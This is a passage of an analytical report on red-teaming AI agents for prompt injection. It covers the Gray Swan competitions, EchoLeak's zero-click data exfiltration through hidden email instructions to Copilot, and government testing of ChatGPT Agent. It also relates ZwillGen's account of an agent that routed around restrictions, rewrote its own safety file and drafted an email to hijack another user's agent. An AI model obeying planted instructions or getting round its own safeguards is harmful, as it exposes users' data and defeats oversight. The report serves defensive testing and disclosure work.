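This is query access with a lot of added context. A stranger who plants text in a real review wouldn't know the surrounding conversation and usually wouldn't see what the agent did next.

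Entrants lacked only the models' names, and they still broke all 13 models. They didn't need to know whether they were attacking a Claude or a Qwen model, because they could keep trying the same one and see how it reacted. This is the competition's most useful result for outside testers. A company can keep its supplier secret and still get a serious test, as long as it lets testers query the agent and see the responses.

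No comparison group knew the names, however, so the results don't show how much the names would have helped. An earlier Microsoft contest did roughly the opposite, naming the models but hiding their responses from the attackers. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports that attackers succeeded there too, although the winner complained about not seeing the responses. One of the top teams said it had adapted its strategies to the two models in use. Knowing the model can evidently help, but attackers can succeed without it.

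The paper on the 2026 competition describes its rates as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to a single planted text, because the entrants knew so much. The rates are an upper bound for an attacker's information but not for skill or effort, because the number of successes was still rising at a roughly constant rate when the competition closed, and GPT-Red later did far better than people on the rebuilt scenarios.

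Gray Swan's rules for the Arena forbid automated tools and require entrants to write their attacks by hand, but one participant in the 2025 competition told Gray Swan about a 4,225-word attack that Claude had mostly or entirely written on request. Neither competition recorded which models, if any, the entrants used for help, so nobody can check whether help from a model in the target's own family made a difference.

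### Robustness, family and capability

Dziemian concludes that a model's family predicts its robustness much better than its capability does. The Claude and GPT models had clearly lower attack success rates than the other models. Open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) were generally less robust, including the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, even though it was trained to resist injection.

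The measure of capability here is GPQA Diamond, an exam of graduate-level science questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on it, yet their ASRs were 8.5% and 4.8%. Across the 13 models, the correlation between exam score and ASR was −0.31, which was not statistically significant. With so few models, the data can't rule out an effect of capability. A standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which is compatible with more capable models being much more robust or slightly less robust.

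Robustness varies even among models from the same developer. The bigger Claude models did better than the smaller ones, but Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, though far larger than GPT-4o, wasn't correspondingly harder to attack. They also found large differences in robustness between OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which are closely related and about equally capable. When Gray Swan replayed attacks from the second competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Robustness seems to depend on how the developer trained each release, so a model's family is only a rough guide to it. A deployer who switches to a newer model from the same company needs a new test.

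Letting the model reason before it acts had mixed effects. In 2025 it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust but barely helped o3-mini. In the replays from the second competition, attacks worked 30% of the time on the reasoning version of Kimi K2 and 35% of the time on the ordinary version.

### Attacks that carry over

For these replays, Gray Swan chose 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario. It ran every one of them against all the models that could handle the scenario. The results depend heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten:

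| Attacks that had beaten | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Claude Opus 4.5, above 10% on all the others |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The rates in the top row are remarkably high, given that attacks often failed when Gray Swan repeated them on the model they had originally worked on. The repeat success rate for the Claude and GPT models was 50% or somewhat higher, so an attack that had worked once on Opus was about as likely to work on a different model as to work on Opus again. But the replay included only 44 attacks that had worked on Opus, so 44% is about 19 attacks.

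Almost no attacks transferred in the other direction, from other models to Opus. Of all the replayed attacks, 2.5%, or about 67, succeeded against Opus, but the replayed set included the 44 that had originally beaten it. If between half and all of those 44 worked again, only about 1% to 2% of the attacks developed on other models worked on Opus.

The researchers think that attacks on well-trained models must exploit something basic about how models follow instructions, while cruder tricks work on weak models. That is plausible, but there may also be a simpler reason. Entrants could try the same idea on several models, so some of the attacks that beat Opus may have worked on easier models first.

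Zou and colleagues reported in 2025 that attacks transferred well between related models, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and took this as a sign of shared weaknesses. The 2026 results are harder to interpret. Among attacks on other models, only those on Sonnet 4.5, a close relative of Opus, also worked on Opus more than 10% of the time. But Sonnet 4.5 was also the second most robust Claude model, and attacks on Haiku 4.5, another relative, worked on Opus at most 10% of the time. Belonging to the same family evidently isn't enough for an attack to transfer to a more robust model, though it may help when the two models are about equally robust.

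All this concerns finished attacks, not the choice of a model to write them.

### Choosing a substitute

The replays suggest that open-weight models are poor practice for attacking a well-defended product, though they are the obvious substitute for outsiders who have few chances to query the real one. Testers quickly find attacks that succeed on these models, but those attacks mostly work on other weak models. If the attacks then fail on the product, the tester has learned very little about whether it is secure.

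Gray Swan relied on this when it published 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B, which it chose because they had worked on none of the closed models. Their number alone therefore doesn't show how often attacks transfer. The replay contained 276 attacks on that Qwen model. If the 95 came from among them, as seems likely, up to two-thirds of the set worked on at least one closed model, probably one of the weaker ones.

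Practising on the most robust model available produces better attacks but takes more attempts. Entrants needed about 200 attempts for each success against Opus, compared with about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A tester who will get only one try at a less robust product might reasonably make those 200 attempts on Opus first, since the resulting attack could have an even chance of working. A tester who can query the product freely would do better to attack it directly, because every other model in the competition was easier to beat than Opus.

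Even a strong substitute replaces only the model. Gray Swan kept the rest of the scenario the same in each replay, including the instructions and tools, and an outsider who has to guess at those could do much worse. A robust substitute also helps less when the target is the most robust model available, as Opus 4.5 was in this competition. Attacks that had beaten Sonnet 4.5 worked on Opus 4.5 more than 10% of the time, and attacks that had beaten any other model worked less often.

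Some attacks needed hardly any adaptation. In 2025, a single template made Gemini 1.5 Flash break the rules in 58% of scenarios, and Llama 3.3 70B in 33%. Another template, from the second competition, presented the whole exchange as a simulation. With only small wording changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Testers can reasonably start with known templates like these before writing attacks tailored to the product.

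### Limits of the results

The competition tested models under conditions that differ from a shipped product's in several ways:

- Each attack consisted of one planted text and one response from the agent. Entrants couldn't build up an attack over several steps, and the researchers say that such attacks have shown some success elsewhere.
- The organisers switched off reasoning by default. That might have affected attacks that imitate reasoning, which had the highest average success rate of the 27 strategies they identified, at 4.3%.
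- Filters and other safeguards around the models were out of scope, and Gray Swan asked developers who normally apply them to turn them off.
- Gray Swan ran each attack only once per model, although the same attack can work one time and fail the next.

The realism of the scenarios also seems to have affected the results. The attack success rate was 4.82% for agents with ordinary tools, 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. The coding scenarios used transcripts of real coding sessions, while language models had simulated parts of the others. The researchers suspect that the real transcripts looked more like what the models had seen in safety training. If so, the simulated scenarios that many outside testers rely on may make agents look more vulnerable than they are.

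Entrants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus and 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main waves. These differences probably don't explain the ranking, because the order of the models stayed largely the same throughout, and the models with high attack success rates hadn't attracted more people. Timing may have mattered more in 2025. OpenAI's o3 arrived late, when entrants had already had weeks to develop their attacks, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it.

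The headcount also overstates participation, since the 50 most active entrants made about 88% of the attempts and had about the same share of the successes. One person contributed all 63 attacks based on the simulation template. This suggests that test organisers gain more from finding a few dozen very good attackers than from attracting hundreds of entrants. It also means that the results depend somewhat on who took part, since Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 might have seemed more robust if that one person had not entered.

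### The sponsors

Several of the companies whose models were attacked helped fund or design the competitions. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* page lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute as sponsors of the $171,800 in prizes in 2025. Anthropic proposed the second competition and made suggestions about its design. Meta helped develop the scenarios, and OpenAI commented on the resulting paper. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists all four companies among Gray Swan's clients and notes that Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

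Anthropic's models came out best. There is good reason to believe the ranking, because entrants didn't know whose model they were attacking, so they couldn't go easy on a sponsor, and a program checked whether the harmful action had taken place. In 2025, experts from the British and American government institutes handled appeals against the automated judges.

A sponsor's influence is more likely to show up in the choice of scenarios and scoring rules. The concealment rule shows how much these choices can matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ASR was 17 times that of Opus, but it carried out the harmful action only about eight times as often. Concealment is a reasonable thing to test and Opus leads on both measures, so the difference isn't evidence of favouritism. But a company that helps write the rules can affect the size of its lead without anyone cheating.

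### Who received the attacks

Gray Swan gives the full set of attack data from the second competition to the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. CAISI says it will use the data to improve its own security tests and advise on future competitions. Each participating developer gets the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight models, for use in training. The public gets the scenarios, the judging system and a small sample of attacks, including the 95 on Qwen. Gray Swan keeps some attacks back so that developers can't train on the whole benchmark.

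According to Forbes, Gray Swan uses the data entrants produce in the Arena to train two commercial products, an automated attacker called Shade and a filter called Cygnal.

Under this cautious division, the 44 attacks on Opus go only to Anthropic and the two government institutes. These attacks are the most likely to work against other companies' models, but the developers of weaker models, who would have the most to learn from them, don't receive them. Sharing the attacks more widely would help those developers train against them, but it would also make a leak more likely, and a leak would expose nearly every agent on the market.

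Independent testers and deployers have only the public material. The scenarios and judging system can be run against any model and could save testers months of work. The published Qwen attacks are safe to release because they don't work on closed models, so they are of little use for testing an agent built on one. Testers of such agents have to write their own attacks, hire a company such as Gray Swan, or ask one of the institutes for help. The 2025 attacks are also hard to get, since Zou and colleagues intended to keep their benchmark as a private leaderboard.

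### Later rounds

In March 2026, Dziemian announced quarterly updates through further competitions with new scenarios and the latest models. The researchers also planned to test every model with and without reasoning, and to use more real transcripts. The leading models in the results, including Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, have since been replaced by newer ones, so updated figures would be useful.

Gray Swan doesn't appear to have published results from a second indirect-injection round. Its *Latest News* page lists a redesigned Arena that opened in October 2026 with a $300,000 challenge, its largest prize pool to date, again run with leading AI developers. In December, Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models that includes an indirect-injection benchmark. The company says it pays for these evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published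 policy on conflicts of interest, which partly addresses the concern about sponsors. The announcement gives scores for how often recent models cheat on their tasks, but no scores for injection.

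## Testing the shipped product with and without the developer's help

Entrants in the Arena competitions attacked models in prepared scenarios, and the second competition left out the filters that companies normally put around their models. Anyone testing a shipped product has to deal with those filters as well as login sessions, network restrictions and ordinary software that may contain bugs. Some testers work at the developer's invitation, while others get the product as customers do.

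In 2025, the American and British government institutes tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent by invitation. That year a start-up also disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it had found by working out on its own how the product behaved.

### A rehearsal on a standard test set

Before it tested a real product, CAISI attacked an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace, and published the exercise in January 2025. Its staff first spent several days fixing bugs in the test set and adding new attack goals. These were to make the agent run a program from an untrusted address, send out the user's files in bulk, or write personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet that day. CAISI could often get the agent to do each of these.

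The red-teamers' new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. The team developed them on some of the office-suite tasks and measured the 81% on tasks it had held back, so the attacks also worked on tasks they weren't written for. The model was an upgrade that resisted the standard attacks much better than its predecessor had, so someone who ran only those might well have concluded that the upgrade had nearly solved the problem.

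CAISI also warned against relying on averages. Its average success rates for one attempt and for 25 cover five goals, which range from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The ransom attack had a low success rate but would do far more damage than the email. Getting the agent to run a malicious program was both likely to work and serious, because it can enable further attacks. A deployer would therefore want separate results for each goal, including results for repeated attempts if an attacker could try more than once.

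CAISI released its improvements to the test set and later reported that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading American ones. NIST's request for information on agent security, in the Federal Register (2026), cites research by CAISI's staff as demonstrating the risk. But the January exercise involved a model in a simulation, so it couldn't show how a real product's defences would affect a hijacked agent.

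### ChatGPT Agent and the software around it

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. The agent works in a computer session and can use websites where the user has logged in. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access to the product helped CAISI's team understand how the system fitted together. The team then attacked the publicly released version. OpenAI doesn't say whether the team could see source code, logs or tool-call traces.

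The team found two previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where they were logged in.

CAISI at first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. It then found that hijacking the agent bypassed those protections. OpenAI hasn't published the technical details, but the general logic is familiar from ordinary security work. An outsider may be unable to reach a flaw behind a barrier, but the agent is already behind it and reads text from outside, so an attacker who can steer the agent doesn't need to get past the barrier.

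Experts looked at two real vulnerabilities and nearly set them aside. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this early misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI's post attributes it to CAISI. The post is the better source because CyberScoop's account draws on it. Testers needed to examine both the software and the model, because someone testing only the software would have set the vulnerabilities aside and someone testing only the model would never have found them.

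The complete attack worked about 50% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts behind this figure. Since the attack needed both parts to work, its success rate is a product:

$$P(\text{full attack}) = P(\text{agent hijacked}) \times P(\text{software flaws work} \mid \text{agent hijacked}).$$

Unlike many software flaws, agents don't behave the same way every time. If the second factor was close to 1, the agent was hijacked in roughly half the runs.

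OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. It doesn't say what it changed, but repairing the software would be enough to stop this attack, even if the agent could still be hijacked. Since nobody has found a way to stop hijacking in a day, the agent may have been about as easy to hijack after the repair as before, with one fewer way to turn a hijacking into a takeover.

CAISI (2025) confirmed the collaboration in late September 2025, about two weeks after OpenAI's post. Its short statement gives no technical details and refers readers to the companies' own posts, so OpenAI is the only source for the success rate and the repair time.

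CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities. We can't learn much from this about whether an attacking model works better when it comes from the same family as its target. CAISI didn't publish a comparison with another model, and the agent may have been useful mainly because it could look around its own environment.

### What deeper access gave UK AISI

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked with OpenAI on a different problem, the safeguards meant to prevent people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. Here the attacker is the user, so the results aren't evidence about hijacking, but the arrangement still shows how much a company can share.

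From May 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI:

- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- versions of the models without some of their guardrails
- its internal policy on biological misuse
- the written-out reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
- the option of having particular safeguards switched off, so that the testers could study the others separately.

OpenAI also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

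The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again. The two sides met about once a week through the release of the product and of GPT-5 in August. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its filters, and others led it to change the product or how it enforced its policies. A few described configuration errors that let harmful content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. Testing the model alone would have missed these errors because they were in the product.

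Towards the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they set off many moderation alarms while developing it. UK AISI and OpenAI infer that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding it. An uninvited tester couldn't have reached this conclusion, because they would have been banned partway through without knowing how close they were to a working attack.

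Anthropic made similar arrangements with both institutes. CyberScoop reports that the institutes found prompt injections that got past Claude's protections and a general jailbreak so serious that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. In May 2026, more developers signed testing agreements with CAISI, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. An agreement to test a model doesn't necessarily cover every product built on it, and the ChatGPT Agent attack depended on the product.

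### EchoLeak

Aim Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI systems, took about three months to reverse-engineer Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its co-founder Adir Gruss described the work to Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*.

Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chat history. The attacker in Aim's scenario had no Copilot account and no contact inside the company, and could only email an employee. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, assumes that the email gets past the spam filter because it is plain text with nothing obviously malicious in it.

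The email then sits in the inbox until the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with the company's internal documents. The hidden instructions direct Copilot to put confidential information into its answer in a form that makes the employee's software send it to the attacker. The most suspicious thing the employee sees is a broken image. The attack evades a detector for injected instructions, a filter that removes outside links, and a browser rule about which sites the page may contact.

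Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. It works only if the victim asks Copilot something that causes it to retrieve the email, but an attacker can make this more likely by making the email relevant to many common office questions.

The testers had more access than their imagined attacker. Only members of an organisation can use Copilot, so they must have had an account and could play the victim as well as the attacker. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's account of the research, shows that they could also read one of the safeguards directly, because the browser has to know which sites the page may contact. They couldn't see the retrieval engine, which chooses the emails and files Copilot reads. They had considered a more precise way of getting the email retrieved,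 but it depended on details of that engine, so they used a cruder one that worked well enough.

Time seems to have mattered more than inside knowledge. Aim's first version of the attack needed the victim to click a link, and a later one needed the victim to accept an invitation to a website. The team kept working until the attack needed neither. Outside evaluators with only a week or two might have stopped at the first version and reported a much less serious problem.

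Ravia gives no success rate. This hardly matters for disclosure, since a single working demonstration is enough to justify a repair. But without a rate, nobody can compare Copilot's robustness with ChatGPT Agent's from these two cases.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection used to extract data from an AI system in production, but Willison (2025), a programmer who has long written about prompt injection, described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The attack was probably new in that it needed no click and got past so many defences. Aim sells guardrails against such flaws, so it has a commercial reason to make them sound alarming. Microsoft has the opposite incentive and still rated the flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

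### Five months to a full repair

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, then found more problems around the same weakness in May. Aim held back its research until the repair was complete and published it on 11 June, when Microsoft also released its advisory. Goldman reports that the repair took five months, while Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May.

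Gruss thought this was very slow. He attributed the delay partly to the problem being new, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. It would be unfair to Microsoft to compare its response with OpenAI's, which took one business day. CAISI already had a working relationship with OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI may have needed to repair only two software flaws, while Microsoft had to deal with a chain that ran through several products and had more than one variant.

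Microsoft made the repair entirely on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, the public record of the flaw, carries a label for services that only the vendor hosts. A repair of this kind protects every customer at once, including those who never read security advisories, but customers cannot inspect it. Aim could repeat its attack and see it fail, but the attack would fail whether Microsoft had removed the underlying weakness or only blocked that wording. A repair can also leave related problems behind, as the April fix did.

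Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. It holds the logs, so it is in the best position to know, but outsiders cannot verify the claim.

### An assistant attacked through its chat window

The contractor that took over a consumer assistant through its chat window is a law firm, ZwillGen, which published its account in July 2026; the original text is on Mondaq. It is hard to know how much of the account to believe, because the testers are the only source. They don't name the product or its maker, or say whether anyone fixed the flaw.

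According to that text, the agent ran commands on its own server as a normal feature of the chat. When it met a restriction, it treated the restriction as a technical problem and looked for another route, so the testers often had to supply only the goal. The agent could change the file containing its safety instructions. After the testers altered that file, the agent helped to map its surroundings and wrote a plan for attacking them, which the team chose not to carry out. The team also had the agent write an email meant to hijack another user's agent, as a proof of concept for an attack that could spread from user to user.

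Nobody outside the team can check these claims or find out how many products have the same weakness. The claims are plausible, though, because CAISI also got useful help from its target, and an agent's rules are not secure if the agent can rewrite them.

The 28 August update of ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) no longer contains the story of the takeover. It describes patterns across several recent assessments in more general terms and doesn't explain the change. A client may have objected, or the firm may have decided that the details were too useful to attackers. It may also have doubted the original claims. The Mondaq copy is therefore best treated as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as evidence of how often it does.

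It isn't clear whether the developer invited this test. The original text refers to clients and to agreed limits on what the team may touch, which suggests that the developer commissioned it. If so, the testers had only the access of an ordinary user, either because the developer gave them no more or because they chose not to use more. A company can permit a test without giving the testers extra access.

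### What the testers could and couldn't see

UK AISI could study safeguards one at a time and read a monitor's reasoning. Aim had to infer most of what it knew about Copilot's defences from what they blocked. That takes longer, but unlike testing with inside access, it also shows whether an outsider can work the defences out. Aim found that it could do so in about three months.

Logs matter because they show whether anyone would have noticed an attack. The alarms that UK AISI set off were an important part of the evidence that OpenAI's safeguards had improved. Aim could show that the employee would see nothing unusual, but could not see what Microsoft's own monitoring might have recorded. On its revised page, ZwillGen recommends that testers keep the agent's plans, tool calls and configuration changes, along with timestamps and logs, so that others can reproduce each finding. A tester who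 has only a chat window can save little more than the conversation.

Neither government institute would have seen much of how other customers had set up their products. OpenAI can open its own systems to testers, but an employer decides which files its staff can reach through an assistant and which outside services to connect. These differences mattered less for EchoLeak, because Aim believed that no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented the attack. They matter more for other flaws. A company that gives its assistant read access to every shared folder has more to lose than one that doesn't, and only a test of that company's own deployment can measure how much more.

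A vendor can also change the model or a filter on its servers without telling anyone, so an uninvited tester's finding is reliable only for the day of the test. By contrast, OpenAI could tell UK AISI what had changed and give it a fixed configuration to test. A company can still change the product after invited testers leave, which is a good reason to have them test again.

The invited testers had less control than Aim over what the public learned. OpenAI described the flaws only in general terms, and CAISI added no technical detail. Aim published its whole attack chain after Microsoft had fixed it, so other companies could check their own products, and Reddy and Gujral could analyse why each defence had failed. Deep access usually comes with confidentiality, so it can help repair one product but leave other companies with less information for protecting theirs.

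The generators from the earlier sections would have been of limited use in either case. They write text that persuades an agent to act, but both attacks also relied on ordinary software flaws that human experts found. UK AISI did use automated attacks alongside manual ones in its work on biological misuse. For tests of a shipped product, having someone on the team who understands browsers and cloud services may matter more than the choice between a Qwen and a Gemma attacker.

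### The legal position of uninvited testers

Microsoft thanked Aim for reporting its findings, but other testers can't count on the same response. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes the risks for people who test AI products without an invitation.

The first obstacle for outside testers is the developer's terms of service. In March 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of what red-teamers do, such as getting around a model's guardrails. A company could close the account of a researcher who broke them, often with no explanation or appeal, and the researcher might need that account for other work. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers,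 so outsiders can't judge how common suspensions were. They also acknowledge that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly banned an artist who was investigating whether its images copied existing work. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars.

Fear of a ban can also affect what people study. Longpre et al. report, based on informal conversations with colleagues, that researchers may choose milder subjects to avoid trouble, and they list tool use among the subjects that get less study as a result. If that is right, agents get less outside scrutiny than chatbots for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they are.

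Outside testers also face legal risk. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond what they were authorised to do. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits over getting around technical measures that protect copyrighted works. Both laws can also lead to criminal charges, and how either applies to an attack on an AI model is unsettled. Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, prosecutors shouldn't charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy isn't law and doesn't stop a company from suing.

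Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies voluntarily offer two safe harbours to people who test in good faith and follow published rules. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue them. Under the technical safe harbour, it promises not to penalise their accounts for the testing and to restore any suspended by mistake. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue does little to help someone who has lost access to the product.

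Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals couldn't get legal protection just by claiming to be researchers, because it depends on how people behave, which they would have to justify afterwards. Someone who stole data or kept a flaw secret to exploit it would not be protected. This works reasonably well for lawsuits but less well for account bans, because a company has to decide within hours whether to stop what looks like an attack. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or non-profit groups approve researchers in advance and give them traceable accounts. Companies that didn't want this could offer a transparent appeal instead.

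Who decides what counts as good faith is just as important. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours in 2024 that covered conventional security problems, such as access to other people's accounts, but each company reserved the sole right to judge good faith. A researcher whose findings embarrassed the company would be relying on its goodwill. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, which suggests that this kind of pressure can change company policy.

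The proposed rules would require testers to stop as soon as they find confidential data, report the flaw and delete their copies. According to its original account, ZwillGen's team collected internal credentials and private keys to prove how serious the problem was. That is normal practice with a client's permission, but the safe harbour probably wouldn't protect an uninvited tester who did the same.

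The proposal only partly protects researchers who test agents, because a hijacked agent may place an order with a shop or log in to a bank. The AI company can give up its own right to sue, but the shop and the bank have made no such promise. If someone else took legal action, the proposed commitment would have the AI company make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith, which might help in court but wouldn't provide immunity. Uninvited testers are much safer legally if they own every account and website that their attack touches.

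### Bug bounties and where to report a flaw

A bug bounty goes some way towards a safe harbour, since it invites anyone to look for certain flaws and pays for the good reports. Its value depends on which flaws it covers. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 channels for reporting AI flaws, some of which pay and some of which don't. Five of them are the most relevant to someone who has hijacked an agent:

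| Channel | Whose systems | What it accepts | Required fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Anthropic's | Vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Google's | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | No |
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | Vulnerabilities | 4 | No |
| OpenAI's content-report form | OpenAI's | Safety incidents | 6–9 | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Anyone's | Vulnerabilities, hazards and some incidents | 9 | No |

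The exclusions are harder to summarise. Google's programme accepts three of the four categories of prompt attack it defines, and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. OpenAI has more than one channel that may cover the same problem. Longpre and colleagues found that a programme's scope often remained ambiguous even after they read its documents carefully.

Hijacking doesn't fit neatly into rules like these. If planted text makes an agent send out a confidential file, most people would call that a security vulnerability. But a company might file it under model behaviour if the text makes the agent ignore the user's request and write something rude, although the underlying weakness is the same. Microsoft registered EchoLeak under a standard category for injection flaws in software, a useful precedent for testers who need to argue that their finding is in scope. The CAISI case suggests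 another problem, because a bounty hunter who had found only the two software flaws could easily have been told that nobody could exploit them.

A flaw reported to one company may not reach the others. Eight of the 12 channels, including the security channels at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, coordinate to some extent with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish reports or share them with competitors. Someone whose attack works on several products has to contact each company separately. In the replays from the 2026 competition, attacks that beat the most robust model often worked on the others too, so the developers who never hear of a flaw may have the weaker products.

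The forms also leave out information that a developer needs to reproduce the problem. Developers told the researchers that they want to know the model's version and how the user reached it, for instance through a website or inside another company's product, but most forms collect only the model's name. A report about an agent would also need to list which tools were connected and what the user had allowed the agent to do, because an attack may depend on them.

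FLARE-AI is a single open-source form meant to fix part of this problem. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only the questions that apply to the flaw being reported. The reporter can send one report to many developers, security agencies and databases, or download it without sending it. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the 49 experts consulted on the design. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, which exposed confusing terms and missing options. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

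Each extra recipient of a report makes a leak more likely, and leaks are a particular risk for agents. Microsoft needed months to fix EchoLeak, and during that time anyone who knew the details could have used them against companies that couldn't protect themselves. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, which avoids creating a single collection for attackers to steal, but the recipients keep their own copies. A tester whose attack works on many products might do better to tell the affected developers first and the public databases after the developers have fixed their products.

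## Evaluators working inside the developer

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outsiders examine the companies themselves, whereas the testers who attacked ChatGPT Agent and Copilot had examined a product. These outsiders, called embedded evaluators, work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, which can include internal tools, training records and conversations with staff. Both companies promised such access after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

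These evaluators mainly look for models that misbehave without an outside attacker, so someone testing a deployed agent for prompt injection may not need the same access. But much of the argument for letting evaluators work inside the developer concerns the limits of query access, which affect both kinds of test.

### What queries miss

In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading closed models consisted mostly of sending queries and reading the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe several gaps that this leaves:

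- The auditor has to guess which inputs matter and can miss rare failures.
- The auditor can't study the parts of a system separately, for instance the model without its filters.
- The choice of queries biases the result. A developer that knows the test can also correct the model's answers to it and leave the underlying fault in place.
- Explanations of a model's behaviour that rest only on its outputs are often unreliable.

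The first three gaps apply directly to injection, but the last matters least because a tester can prove that an agent sent the money without explaining why it did.

Casper and colleagues recommend adding white-box access, which allows stronger attacks and lets an auditor retrain the model to bring out dormant abilities. They also recommend "outside-the-box" access to the developer's internal records, including source code.

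White-box access usually raises the fear of theft. "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" describes a version that avoids most of that risk, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model through the developer's systems but can't copy the weights. According to the paper, this permits every technique that full white-box access permits, apart from the copying. A developer that refuses deep access only because someone might steal the model therefore has a weak argument, although building such an interface presumably takes some work.

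The benefit of white-box attacks is less clear for prompt injection, since Nasr and colleagues found their gradient-based method unreliable. Casper and colleagues are right that resistance to a white-box attacker is a stronger assurance than resistance to an ordinary one, but only if the white-box attack is good, and white-box attacks on agents often haven't been.

### What queries do well

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should get at least query access. They note that it is easy to grant and lets an auditor attribute a bad answer to the system with certainty, whereas suspicious training data or source code is less conclusive. Queries also protect trade secrets, cost relatively little, and let auditors run the same test on different systems and on new versions of the same one.

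They accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice. Where these matter, they would add other evidence, such as token probabilities, but they think an auditor often doesn't need access to the whole training process.

The two papers are mostly compatible, since one sets a minimum and the other describes what closer scrutiny takes, but they differ on how much evidence from inside a model is worth. Both seem partly right about hijacking. A completed transfer to the attacker's account proves the weakness whatever the internals look like, as Cen and Alur would expect. A series of failed attacks is much weaker evidence that the agent is secure, and knowing the safeguards, or being able to switch them off, helps testers most in that case.

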